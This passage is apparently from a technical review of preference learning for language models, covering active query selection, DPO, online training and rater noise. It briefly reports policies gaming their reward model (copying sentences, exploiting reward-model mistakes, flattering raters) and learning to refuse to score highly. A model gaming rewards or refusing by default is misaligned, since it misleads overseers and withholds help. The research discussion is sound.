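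This goal is open to question. In the example with 100 pairs, the greedy method uses about half of its 200 questions on a single pair on which raters are split almost evenly. Choosing the wrong answer there would make very little difference to a user. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all the answers, including the second and third best. They leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the policy that developers train with it.

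### Tests that trained the policy

Several studies have measured the policy itself. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SEA, a system based on Thompson sampling. For each Reddit post, the current policy writes several summaries. SEA draws one reward model from an ensemble and takes the summary that model scores highest.

How SEA chooses the second summary depends on who will see the pair. If the raters are ordinary users of a chatbot, both answers should be good, so SEA draws again and picks another favourite. SEA can show paid raters a bad answer, so for them it picks the summary for which the ensemble's members differ most in predicting whether it beats the first. In the researchers' tests, choosing two favourites gave the best answers during training, but the policy learned more slowly. The version for paid raters produced the best final policy,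 ahead of a rule based only on disagreement.

SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many comparisons as training on random pairs of fresh summaries to reach the same quality. It did well on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. An earlier active method, APL, had a clear advantage over random pairs on the smallest model but almost none on the largest. SEA's lead comes partly from its choice of questions and partly from also training the policy on comparisons labelled by the ensemble, which take no human time.

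Labels that need no human judgement seem to explain most of the benefit that Ji, He and Gu (2024) reported in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*. Their method, ADPO, builds on direct preference optimisation, in which the policy's probabilities imply a reward for each answer. When the implied rewards for two answers are far apart, ADPO uses the policy's prediction as the label. A person judges the pair only when the rewards are close.

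| Training | Labels requested | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Ordinary, complete | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without its own predictions | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

ADPO beat ordinary training with about half the labels, but ordinary training also did almost as well when it stopped early. Without the policy's own predictions, ADPO did worse than ordinary training with fewer labels. The full method's lead also depends on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On the other five benchmarks together, it did slightly worse than complete ordinary training. A policy can also rely too much on its own predictions. With a lower threshold and only 16,000 requested labels, ADPO's mathematics score fell from 27.9 before training to 20.4.

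Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, chose questions to suit the model being trained. For each pair of answers, they calculated the direction in which the comparison would change the model's internal numbers. They then picked pairs whose directions differed most from those of earlier pairs, including pairs already in the same batch, so that the model would not learn the same thing from all 50 questions in a batch. Three models trained this way on summaries and long answers generally earned higher rewards than when trained with rival methods. One rival, APL, did worse than random selection on one of the three models, Llama-2.

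They also gave two versions of the same model different initial training, then tried three sets of comparisons on each. The set that worked best for one version worked worst for the other. A set chosen for one model may therefore work poorly for another.

### Close contests or clear winners

The methods so far mostly look for comparisons whose results are uncertain. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that these may be the wrong comparisons for training a policy. Thirty language models answered each prompt, and the researchers used different rules to choose which two answers to compare. They then used the dataset from each rule to train a policy directly and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

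| Which two answers the rule compares | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two at random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The pair with the most uncertain result (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two that are probably good (double Thompson sampling) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One probably good and one probably bad (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
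| A large model's answer and a small model's (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The researchers treated differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, InfoMax led to a clearly worse policy than random selection did and a reward model of about the same quality. The rules that favoured a large gap led to much better policies. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave better results than 60,000 random ones. More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers.

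A likely explanation is that training on a comparison pushes the policy towards one answer and away from the other. This push is in a useful direction when one answer is much better, but it has little to do with quality when the two are almost equally good. Liu and colleagues also noted that pairs of similar quality give a weaker training signal.

Pairs with an obvious winner should teach a reward model little, since it can already predict which answer will win. DeltaQwen fits this expectation, producing the best policy but by far the worst reward model. DeltaUCB, however, produced the best reward model. It looks for gaps that could be large given what the model doesn't yet know, so it still asks about answers whose quality is uncertain. The conflict between teaching the reward model and training the policy therefore arises with some rules but is avoidable. It also depends on the training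 algorithm, since random pairs did much better with two alternatives to direct preference optimisation, provided there were enough pairs.

Developers may not need to pay raters to judge pairs with an obvious winner. ADPO and SEA both train the policy partly on labels that a model supplies. This suggests that raters could judge the disputed pairs while the reward model labels the clear ones, although none of these studies tested that arrangement on its own.

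### Who answered the questions

None of the six studies of language models sent its chosen questions to people.

| Study | Source of the answers |
|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | A program that classifies sentiment, for film reviews; stored comparisons, for the assistant |
| Liu and colleagues | A reward model and, in one test, the language model GPT-4o-mini |
| Ji and colleagues | Stored comparisons that they describe as human |
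| Zhao and Jun | Stored human comparisons |
| Melikidze and colleagues | A language model |
| Lin and colleagues | Reward models trained on human comparisons |

Researchers can try many methods cheaply with simulated answers but, as in the tests before 2017, these answers don't show how much human time a method saves. A method that selects closely matched pairs gives people harder questions, which probably take longer to answer and lead to more mistakes.

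### When random choice is good enough

Active selection also has computing costs. ActiveDPO has to calculate a direction of change for thousands of candidate pairs in every round, while random selection costs almost nothing. Random selection is a reasonable choice in several situations:

- The budget covers most of the available prompts. Das and colleagues' problem disappears if developers can ask about every prompt.
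- The prompts are much alike, so that any sample resembles the rest. Stanford expects the largest gains from active selection with varied prompts and fewer than 10,000 comparisons.
- The answers are very noisy. Lin and colleagues expect all selection methods to perform similarly in that case.
- The developers can't trust the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. In the early Atari work, choosing by disagreement was no better than choosing at random.

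The evidence on model size is mixed. Stanford lists large models among the cases where active selection helps, because it reduces overfitting. Lin and colleagues found that the choice of method mattered less for larger models. APL lost its advantage as models grew, but SEA kept its advantage up to 6.9 billion parameters. All of these models are small by current standards, so a developer of a leading model would have to test whether the gains carry over.

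Developers who use active selection still need some randomly chosen comparisons for testing, because a test set of unusually difficult questions would misrepresent how often the reward model is right on ordinary ones.

### Asking the user

The methods above collect judgements for training, and most people who use the finished system never take part. But an assistant can also ask its user what they want before starting a task. The answer then applies to that user alone, and the question doesn't have to be a choice between two finished attempts.

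In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) let a language model write the questions, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). The model asks the user open-ended questions or invents borderline cases for them to judge. It then uses the transcript to predict the user's decisions in new cases. The researchers tested this with real people on recommending articles, deciding when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and setting rules for valid email addresses.

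The interviews often led to better predictions than instructions users had written or examples they had labelled. Participants said the interviews took less effort and raised points they had not thought of. The language model chose its questions without calculating how informative the answers would be.

Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, combined questions written by a language model with information gain. In their example, Sarah wants an app icon for her hiking club and types only "an app icon for hiking". The system then works in four steps:

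1. A language model lists features that Sarah has not specified, such as the main object, the style and the colours.
2. It estimates which complete designs she might have in mind, given what she has said so far.
3. The system asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. It shows the possible answers as pictures, such as a mountain, a boot or a trail.
4. It adds her choice to a list of requirements, which she can edit, and either asks again or turns the list into a prompt for the image generator.

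In a study of 128 people working on their own tasks, participants rated the images as 19.8% closer to what they wanted than images from prompts they wrote by hand, and reported no extra workload. Both results are self-reported, and people who have just answered several questions about what they want may be more likely to see it in the images. Wen and colleagues also found that the questions helped people form preferences they could not have stated at the start. Someone who had never thought about boots may want them after seeing them, so the questions can shape the preferences they are meant to discover.

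### When a question is worth the interruption

Information gain measures how much a system learns from an answer, which can differ from how much the answer improves its decisions. Suppose someone tells an assistant to send a report to Alex, and the address book lists two people with that name. The assistant is 90% sure which one is meant. Sending the report to the right person earns 10 points and sending it to the wrong one loses 40. Sending it without asking therefore earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40, or 5 points on average. Asking first guarantees the 10 points before deducting any for the interruption, so the assistant should ask if that deduction is less than 5.

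If the assistant only has to prepare a draft for the user to check, a draft addressed to the wrong Alex is still worth 8 points because it is easy to fix. Acting at once is worth 9.8 points on average, so asking is worthwhile only if its penalty is less than 0.2 points. The answer would provide 0.47 bits of information in both cases, but it is worth 25 times as much in the first.

Assistance games build this calculation into the system's whole task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced these games, which are also known by the paper's title. A person and a robot act in the same world and share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot does best by learning about the reward while it works, from anything the person does. It has a reason to ask a question only when the answer could change its plans.

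An assistance game also gives the person a reason to act differently. In one example, a person shows a robot around a map with several high-reward areas. Someone acting alone would go straight to the best area, and the robot would learn little about the others. In the game, the person does better to visit all the good areas so that the robot learns where they are.

Ordinary preference learning collects answers first, then acts on the learned reward. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes what a system can gain by asking questions while it acts. A robot that doesn't know which pie someone wants can make the crust, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling when the person is available. It needs to ask only about fillings that are in the kitchen.

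This is difficult because the robot has to plan for every reward the person might have and every answer they might give, and the number of combinations soon becomes enormous. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) made progress on this with an assistant that helps someone build a house in the game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible designs they have in mind. The assistant predicts what the person will do next and uses those predictions to plan its own moves. In a study with real players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. It learned what they wanted by watching where they placed and removed blocks, so it could help without interrupting them.

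## Training the policy and repeating the loop

Once the reward model can score new summaries, developers train the policy to earn high scores while staying close to the reference policy. A single quantity, the objective, combines the two aims, and training tries to make it as large as possible:

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference policy)

The number β sets how heavily training penalises the new policy for moving away from the old one. A large β keeps the two policies close, and a small β gives the reward more weight.

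### The best policy for a given reward

Suppose the assistant could write only three summaries of the beach post. The first mentions only that the writer has a date, the second also mentions the beach, and the third adds that this is his first date. The reference policy writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

We can find the policy that maximizes the objective by multiplying each old probability by e^(r/β), where r is the summary's reward, and dividing the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to 2.79.

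| Summary | Old probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Date and beach | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| First date ever, and beach | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With β = 1, the average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35. The KL divergence is 0.32, so the objective is 1.03. A policy that always wrote the last summary would earn a reward of 2, but its KL divergence would be 1.61, so its objective would be only 0.39. That is lower than the old policy's objective of 0.70, which has no KL divergence to subtract.

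No other policy does better, because all three summaries now have the same net reward, which is the reward minus the penalty. The penalty on each summary is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For the last summary this is 0.97, which leaves a net reward of 2 − 0.97, or 1.03. The other two summaries have become less likely, so their penalties are negative, at −0.03 and −1.03, and their net rewards are also 1.03. Since the penalty on a summary grows as it becomes more likely, moving probability from one summary to another would lower the objective.

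Because the formula multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, that policy still strongly influences the result. At β = 1, an answer that starts out a million times less likely than another needs a reward 13.8 points higher to become equally likely. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

### Approaching it by trial and error

With three summaries, anyone can work out the new probabilities by hand. The model that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows more than 2.5 billion texts of just two tokens. No program can add up the products for every possible summary, so developers use reinforcement learning to approach the best policy step by step. With PPO, the algorithm used in most of the early work, a round of training goes roughly as follows:

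1. The policy writes a summary for each post in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each summary, and the program subtracts the penalty for straying from the reference policy.
3. Another network, the value function, predicts the net reward that the policy usually earns at that point. The difference between the actual and predicted figures is the advantage.
4. PPO makes the tokens in better-than-expected summaries more probable and the tokens in worse ones less probable. It limits how far the probabilities can move in one update.
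5. The updated policy writes summaries for the next batch.

At the best policy, every summary has the same net reward, so none does better or worse than expected and the updates cancel out.

The procedure runs several large networks at once. Stiennon and colleagues used a policy, a reward model and a value function of equal size. They kept the value function separate from the policy because its updates could otherwise damage the policy early in training.

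Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances from the reference policy. So for some experiments they set a target distance and had the program adjust β after each batch, raising it by up to 2% if the policy was too far from the reference and lowering it if the policy was too close.

They also checked how close PPO came to the best policy. They estimated the best possible reward by sampling many texts from the original model and reweighting them by e^(r/β). After two million attempts, the number used in their main experiments, the trained policy's reward was still well below this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

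### Skipping the reward model

The equal net rewards in the example make a shortcut possible. If reward minus penalty is the same for every answer to a prompt, then each answer's reward must be

r = β ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant

Any policy therefore implies a reward for every answer it could write. The constant depends on the sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute, but it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards:

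P(A over B) = σ(β ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)))

Here π(A) is the probability that the policy gives to answer A, and π_ref(A) is the probability that the reference policy gives to it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this formula to train a policy directly on comparisons. The method, DPO, adjusts the policy to make these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible, using the same logarithmic loss that is used to train a reward model. It needs no separate reward model or value function, and the policy doesn't generate answers during training.

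At the start, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so every implied reward is zero and the predicted chance of each choice is 50%. Training on each comparison then raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The adjustment is larger when the choice is unexpected, as with a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

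They tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On the task of writing positive film reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On Reddit posts, the language model GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than the posters' own about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. When human judges compared summaries from the two methods, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. Fine-tuning the model only on the summaries that raters had chosen did not significantly improve it, so the rejected summaries were an important part of the training data.

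These results made the simpler method look like a complete replacement for reward models and reinforcement learning, which developers had by then used for four years. But the reason for those extra steps turned out to be harder to establish.

### How the method reached language models

Ziegler and colleagues applied the 2017 procedure to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Raters saw four texts at a time and picked the best, so they judged more options for each prompt they read. With 5,000 such choices, the model learned to continue stories in a happier or more vividly descriptive style. Raters preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

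Training the model to summarise took 60,000 human choices. Raters preferred its summaries to those from the same model trained only on human-written summaries 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 80% for news articles. They even preferred them to the human-written summaries. The explanation was that the model had learned to copy whole sentences from the original text. Copied sentences made up 71% of those it wrote for Reddit posts and 98% of those for news articles. Copying the first three sentences of the original did slightly better than the model.

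Copying made the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 8 from the model trained on demonstrations. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, so copying was the easiest way for the policy to get good ratings.

Stiennon and colleagues repeated the summary work in 2020 with larger models and closer supervision of the raters. They compared summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the posters themselves. Their main measure was how often raters preferred a model's summary to the poster's own. Raters preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on comparisons 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on demonstrations.

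The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their advantage over the demonstration-trained models at 6.7 billion parameters. After the researchers adjusted for length, raters still preferred the larger preference-trained model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time. Raters also gave its summaries full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the demonstration-trained model of the same size. That model learned from about 117,000 human summaries, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the result.

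In 2022, OpenAI extended the method from a single task to the range of tasks its customers requested. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3, in three stages. About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly because training a larger one could be unstable.

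In 73.4% of comparisons, raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained only on the demonstrations. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. People who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

InstructGPT had received more human work than the demonstration-only model, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of work used the raters' time better. Preference training also made InstructGPT worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The developers greatly reduced this decline by mixing in some of the original next-token training.

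### Fresh feedback every week

Anthropic's researchers made repeating the loop part of their design. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), people held open-ended conversations with models of 52 billion parameters. At each turn, they chose the more helpful of two replies and continued from there. In separate sessions, people tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two.

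The helpfulness comparisons came from three sources:

- 44,000 from the initial model
- 52,000 from a model that usually wrote 16 replies and showed the one that an early reward model scored highest
- 22,000 from policies trained by reinforcement learning, which the researchers replaced about once a week for five weeks

Each week, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on all of them, and used those models to train new policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so they gave the raters several versions of the policy at once to keep the comparisons varied.

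Bai and colleagues started with a model trained to behave as if it had just read sample conversations with a good assistant. They did not train a model on demonstrations alone, but they did hire professional writers to compose high-quality replies. Raters preferred the final model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time, though the researchers warn that this may not reflect performance on real tasks.

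They expected the weekly rounds to help because comparisons between mediocre answers teach a reward model little about excellent ones. The reward models were less accurate when both replies scored highly, though two good replies are also harder to tell apart. The final reward model correctly predicted raters' choices 74% of the time on replies from the initial model, 70% on the best-of-16 replies and 67% on replies from the weekly policies.

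In the sessions on harmful replies, people always continued from the worse reply, so the later turns contained few examples of handling a harmful request well. With so few good examples, the policy could score highly by refusing and had little opportunity to learn to explain why a request was harmful or to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues planned to have people choose the best reply instead.

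### Does fresh human feedback help?

Bai and colleagues tested the effect of the new rounds by training two policies with identical settings, each on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. One set came entirely from the initial model, and the other was drawn equally from the three sources. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the improvement was not due merely to more data. However, a third of the mixture came from the best-of-16 model, so the test does not isolate the value of the weekly rounds. The raters may also have improved during the project.

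Ziegler and colleagues had run a more direct test three years earlier. They collected 60,000 human choices, either all at once on the original model's outputs or throughout training on the current policy's outputs. Raters preferred the policy trained with continuous collection 65% of the time on news articles. They also preferred it on Reddit posts, where the share appears as 71% in one place in the paper and 64% in another. Continuous collection made no difference for the happy and descriptive story continuations, perhaps because those tasks needed so little data.

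Continuous collection was also hard to run. A bug in any part could stop the whole system, and by the time the researchers identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. They recommended collecting data in batches instead and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains, as Stiennon and colleagues later did.

### Why new answers help without new judgements

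Developers can also refresh the data without collecting more human judgements. The current policy generates new answers, and the existing reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning does this throughout training, and an online version of DPO does it by turning the scores into new comparisons. Ordinary offline DPO uses only the original comparisons. This kind of online training usually works better, which is surprising because it adds no new information about people's preferences.

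Swamy and colleagues proved that fitting a reward model and then finding its best policy gives the same result as fitting the policy directly, if two assumptions hold. The reward model must be able to represent exactly the rewards that the possible policies imply, and training must always find the best fit. The equivalence is like finding the best estimate of a temperature in Celsius and converting it to Fahrenheit, instead of estimating it in Fahrenheit from the start. The reward model cannot add information to the comparisons, though it can lose some. The result holds however many comparisons there are and whatever answers they cover.

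In their experiments, however, online training worked better. They trained models from the Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts, starting the policy and the reward model from the same fine-tuned model and using the same human comparisons for both. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and DPO trained it on the two that the reward model scored highest and lowest. The offline version applied DPO directly to the human comparisons, with everything else the same. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training even improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same comparisons.

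The researchers then examined several possible explanations.

- **The policy's own answers are more useful to train on.** This does not explain where the benefit comes from, since the labels come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons.
- **Offline training fails to keep the policy close to the reference policy.** Both versions used the same penalty, and the gap remained. In earlier work, adding a further penalty to DPO had not completely closed the gap either.
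- **Extra answers make it easier for training to find a good policy.** Scoring answers to nearly three times as many prompts brought almost no improvement.
- **A reward model can make better use of varied data.** The researchers repeated the test with comparisons between summaries from a single model, and online training still improved on offline DPO.
- **A reward model copes better with unfamiliar answers.** It did, but it was also more accurate on familiar ones, so the difference still needed an explanation.

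None of these tests rules out a contribution from the factor in question, but together they suggest that something else is at work.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation–verification gap, the idea that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. In their maze example, a reward model needs to learn only that a good route reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every point. If neural networks learn simple rules from less data, the reward model can learn a good rule from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then needs to consider only policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas offline training has to search among all possible policies.

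If this idea is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is no easier than writing. The researchers first tested this by limiting summaries to two words, which makes writing much simpler. Online training then improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. The researchers also replaced the raters' preferences with ROUGE-L, a version of the word-matching measure ROUGE. To judge by ROUGE-L, a model has to know the human-written summary used for comparison, and a model that knows that summary can copy it. Online training gave no improvement in this test.

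Both results fit the explanation, but neither proves it. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve. And if a reward model cannot predict ROUGE-L scores well, online training would have nothing useful to learn from it, whether or not writing was harder than judging.

Razin, Lin and colleagues soon challenged part of the argument in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). If a DPO-trained policy predicts preferences poorly because it has to learn to write as well as judge, it should do especially badly at tasks where writing is much harder than judging. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but there is probably no quick general way to find one. After the policy was trained on correct and incorrect routes, its implied rewards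 distinguished them with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the 98.0% of an ordinary reward model, even though the policy could not produce a single correct route.

This is possible because the implied reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how high it is. If training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a billion to three in a billion, its implied reward goes up, but the policy will still almost never write it. Razin and colleagues therefore instead attribute the weakness of implied rewards to an overreliance on exact wording. Raising the reward of one answer may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. In tests on six language models, implied rewards were usually less accurate than ordinary reward models when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but they were as accurate or more accurate when the subject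 changed to mathematics or code.

These experiments show that having to learn to write does not by itself explain why a model judges badly. They measured only how well models judge answers, so the gap may still matter when training a policy.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the theory's assumptions fail. A reward model's network may be too small to represent the true reward, or the policy may be unable to represent the best behaviour. They proved the following results, assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect training.

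| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the best behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A reward model with reinforcement learning and DPO do equally well |
| Yes | No | The reward model with reinforcement learning does at least as well, sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
| No | No | Either may win; if both have the same limits they tie, and online DPO can beat them both |

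In the second case, even online DPO cannot always match full reinforcement learning. A team with a small policy and a good reward model therefore has a reason to use full reinforcement learning, while a team with a weak reward model may do better without it.

Reward models have another advantage over DPO when data is limited and the true reward is simple. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the reward depends on only k of d possible features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model fitted to rely on only a few features can reduce it to about k·ln(d)/n. With 1,000 features, 5 of which matter, and 10,000 comparisons, these expressions give 0.1 and about 0.003, leaving out constants. The reward's simplicity is hard to exploit in DPO, which represents the reward only through the policy's probabilities. The result supports learning a simple reward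 separately, though the task was designed to show the difference.

The gap also varies between tasks. In experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models were reliably better at checking facts than at producing them, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. It also cites work in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will be better at judging a particular kind of answer than at writing it.

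### Later tests of online training

Online training has also shown an advantage in larger experiments. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared offline DPO with versions that refreshed the policy's answers after every training step or every few steps. It tested them on open-ended requests and on tasks with answers that a program can check. All the refreshed versions did much better than offline DPO. On open-ended requests, fully online DPO increased the win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark by 56.6% and the score on the ArenaHard benchmark by 45.6%, relative to offline DPO.

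Updating the answer-writing model every 5 or 10 steps worked about as well as updating it every step. This lets developers generate answers in batches while training continues. On open-ended requests, however, an interval of 100 steps was too unstable to use.

Fresh answers helped much less in *CroCo* (2026), a test on Danish. The paper trained EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages, with scores from a reward model that other developers had built. Offline DPO improved the average result on Danish tasks by about 0.6 within 200 steps and kept the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting point and varied much more. The paper suggests that online training keeps adapting the policy to whatever the reward model scores too highly, while offline training uses the scores only once, to label a fixed set of answers. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the paper compared the two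 methods on only one policy and one reward model, but it fits Malik and colleagues' finding that PPO often worked badly with reward models built from a different model than the policy.

Online training therefore depends on a reward model that can reliably score the policy's new answers, and on a policy that produces some good ones. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes online preference training mainly as a way of reshaping what a model can already do. Online training can reveal ranking mistakes that a fixed dataset would hide, but the answers the model produces still limit what it can learn.

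### Preferences beside other training signals

In early 2025, Swamy and colleagues observed that developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model first and then used online reinforcement learning, even though simpler alternatives existed. They also pointed to newer models built for complex reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which were trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts.

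The same algorithms can work with rewards from a program or a reward model. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and a reward model can score the response to an open-ended request. Human preferences are most useful for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, relevance and what to leave out of a summary. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* found the same pattern with both kinds of reward, so a developer does not need a separate training method for each.

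### When to collect another round

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated rounds of human feedback as effective but costly and slow. Before starting another round, a team should therefore find out whether the policy has failed to learn to produce answers the reward model scores highly, or whether the reward model scores the policy's new answers incorrectly.

If the policy can still improve, the team can use it to generate more answers and score them with the existing reward model. This takes computing time but no human time, and in Swamy and colleagues' experiments it improved a policy that had already been trained on every human comparison available.

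If the reward model is wrong, more training against it will not help, and people need to judge the new answers. A small sample of fresh comparisons can show whether it is wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, when a new answer scores 1 point higher than an old one, raters should prefer the new answer about 73% of the time. If they prefer such answers only 55% of the time, the reward model is overstating the improvement. In their weekly rounds, Bai and colleagues found that raters' preferences between successive policies did not match the reward model's predictions.

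They also used a check that needs no new judgements. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the models to train the policy. The two models' scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was starting to benefit from that model's particular mistakes. This check can miss mistakes that both models share, for example because the same raters supplied both halves.

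A fall in the reward model's accuracy is harder to interpret, because raters also find it harder to choose between answers as the answers improve. Before paying for another large batch of comparisons, a team can have several people judge the same pairs. If they agree with one another but not with the reward model, the model can still learn from their judgements. If they are split, more of the same questions will probably improve the model little.

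## How far people's answers can be trusted

Preference learning treats raters' answers as measurements of what people want. The usual way of fitting a reward model makes five assumptions about them:

- Each rater has a stable preference between the two options.
- The chance of choosing an option depends only on the difference between the options' rewards.
- Mistakes are random.
- Raters are interchangeable, so it does not matter who answers.
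- The wording and layout of the question make no difference.

Each of these fails at least some of the time, but some failures do much more damage than others.

### Random mistakes and shared biases

Suppose raters answer 10% of questions at random, the rate that Christiano and colleagues allowed for in 2017. Half of those random answers go to each option. If attentive raters would choose summary A with probability P, the developers observe a rate of

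0.05 + 0.9P

A true rate of 69% then appears as 67%, and a true rate of 99% appears as 94%. An even split stays even, and any summary that attentive raters prefer still wins most of its comparisons. The noise doesn't change the order of the scores, but it shrinks the differences between them, so a true difference of 0.80 appears as 0.71. Collecting more answers makes up for the lost precision, and about 23% more are enough when a contest is close.

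A few saboteurs do limited harm. Suppose an honest rater would prefer the first of two behaviours with probability P. If 5% of answers are reversed, the first is chosen at a rate of 0.95P + 0.05(1 − P) = 0.05 + 0.9P, the same as if 10% of answers were random.

A bias that raters share is much worse. Suppose summary A is more accurate than summary B, and this gives it a 0.4-point advantage, so that 60% of raters would choose it. But B sounds more confident, and every rater unknowingly gives it an extra 0.8 points for that. Now only 40% choose A. The reward model can't separate the effect of tone from real quality, so it learns to reward confidence more than accuracy. Collecting more answers from the same raters only reinforces this error.

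The longer summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' work and the copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' may both reflect such biases. Raters who like to see their own opinions confirmed can train a policy to flatter them. It is often hard to tell how much of such an effect is bias, since raters may prefer a longer summary because it looks thorough or because it tells them more.

### Do raters have a preference to report?

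The most basic of the five assumptions is that people have stable preferences, since the others make little sense without it. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that this assumption often fails for the questions about values that matter most in training an assistant. In 1964, Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions again months later, their answers on several issues bore little relation to their earlier ones. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

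Some people form a preference while answering. Their choice may depend on details that should not matter, such as whether a doctor says a treatment has a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate. People sometimes choose one option in a direct comparison but give the other a higher score.

Raters can also interpret the same question differently. When asked which reply is more helpful, one rater may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for practical steps. Each will answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the misunderstanding.

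Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers drop or downweight answers with no preference behind them. A preference that someone forms on the spot can still be useful. For example, a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, as long as the variation comes from weighing real considerations and not from the order of the options. If raters understand a question differently, developers should rewrite it.

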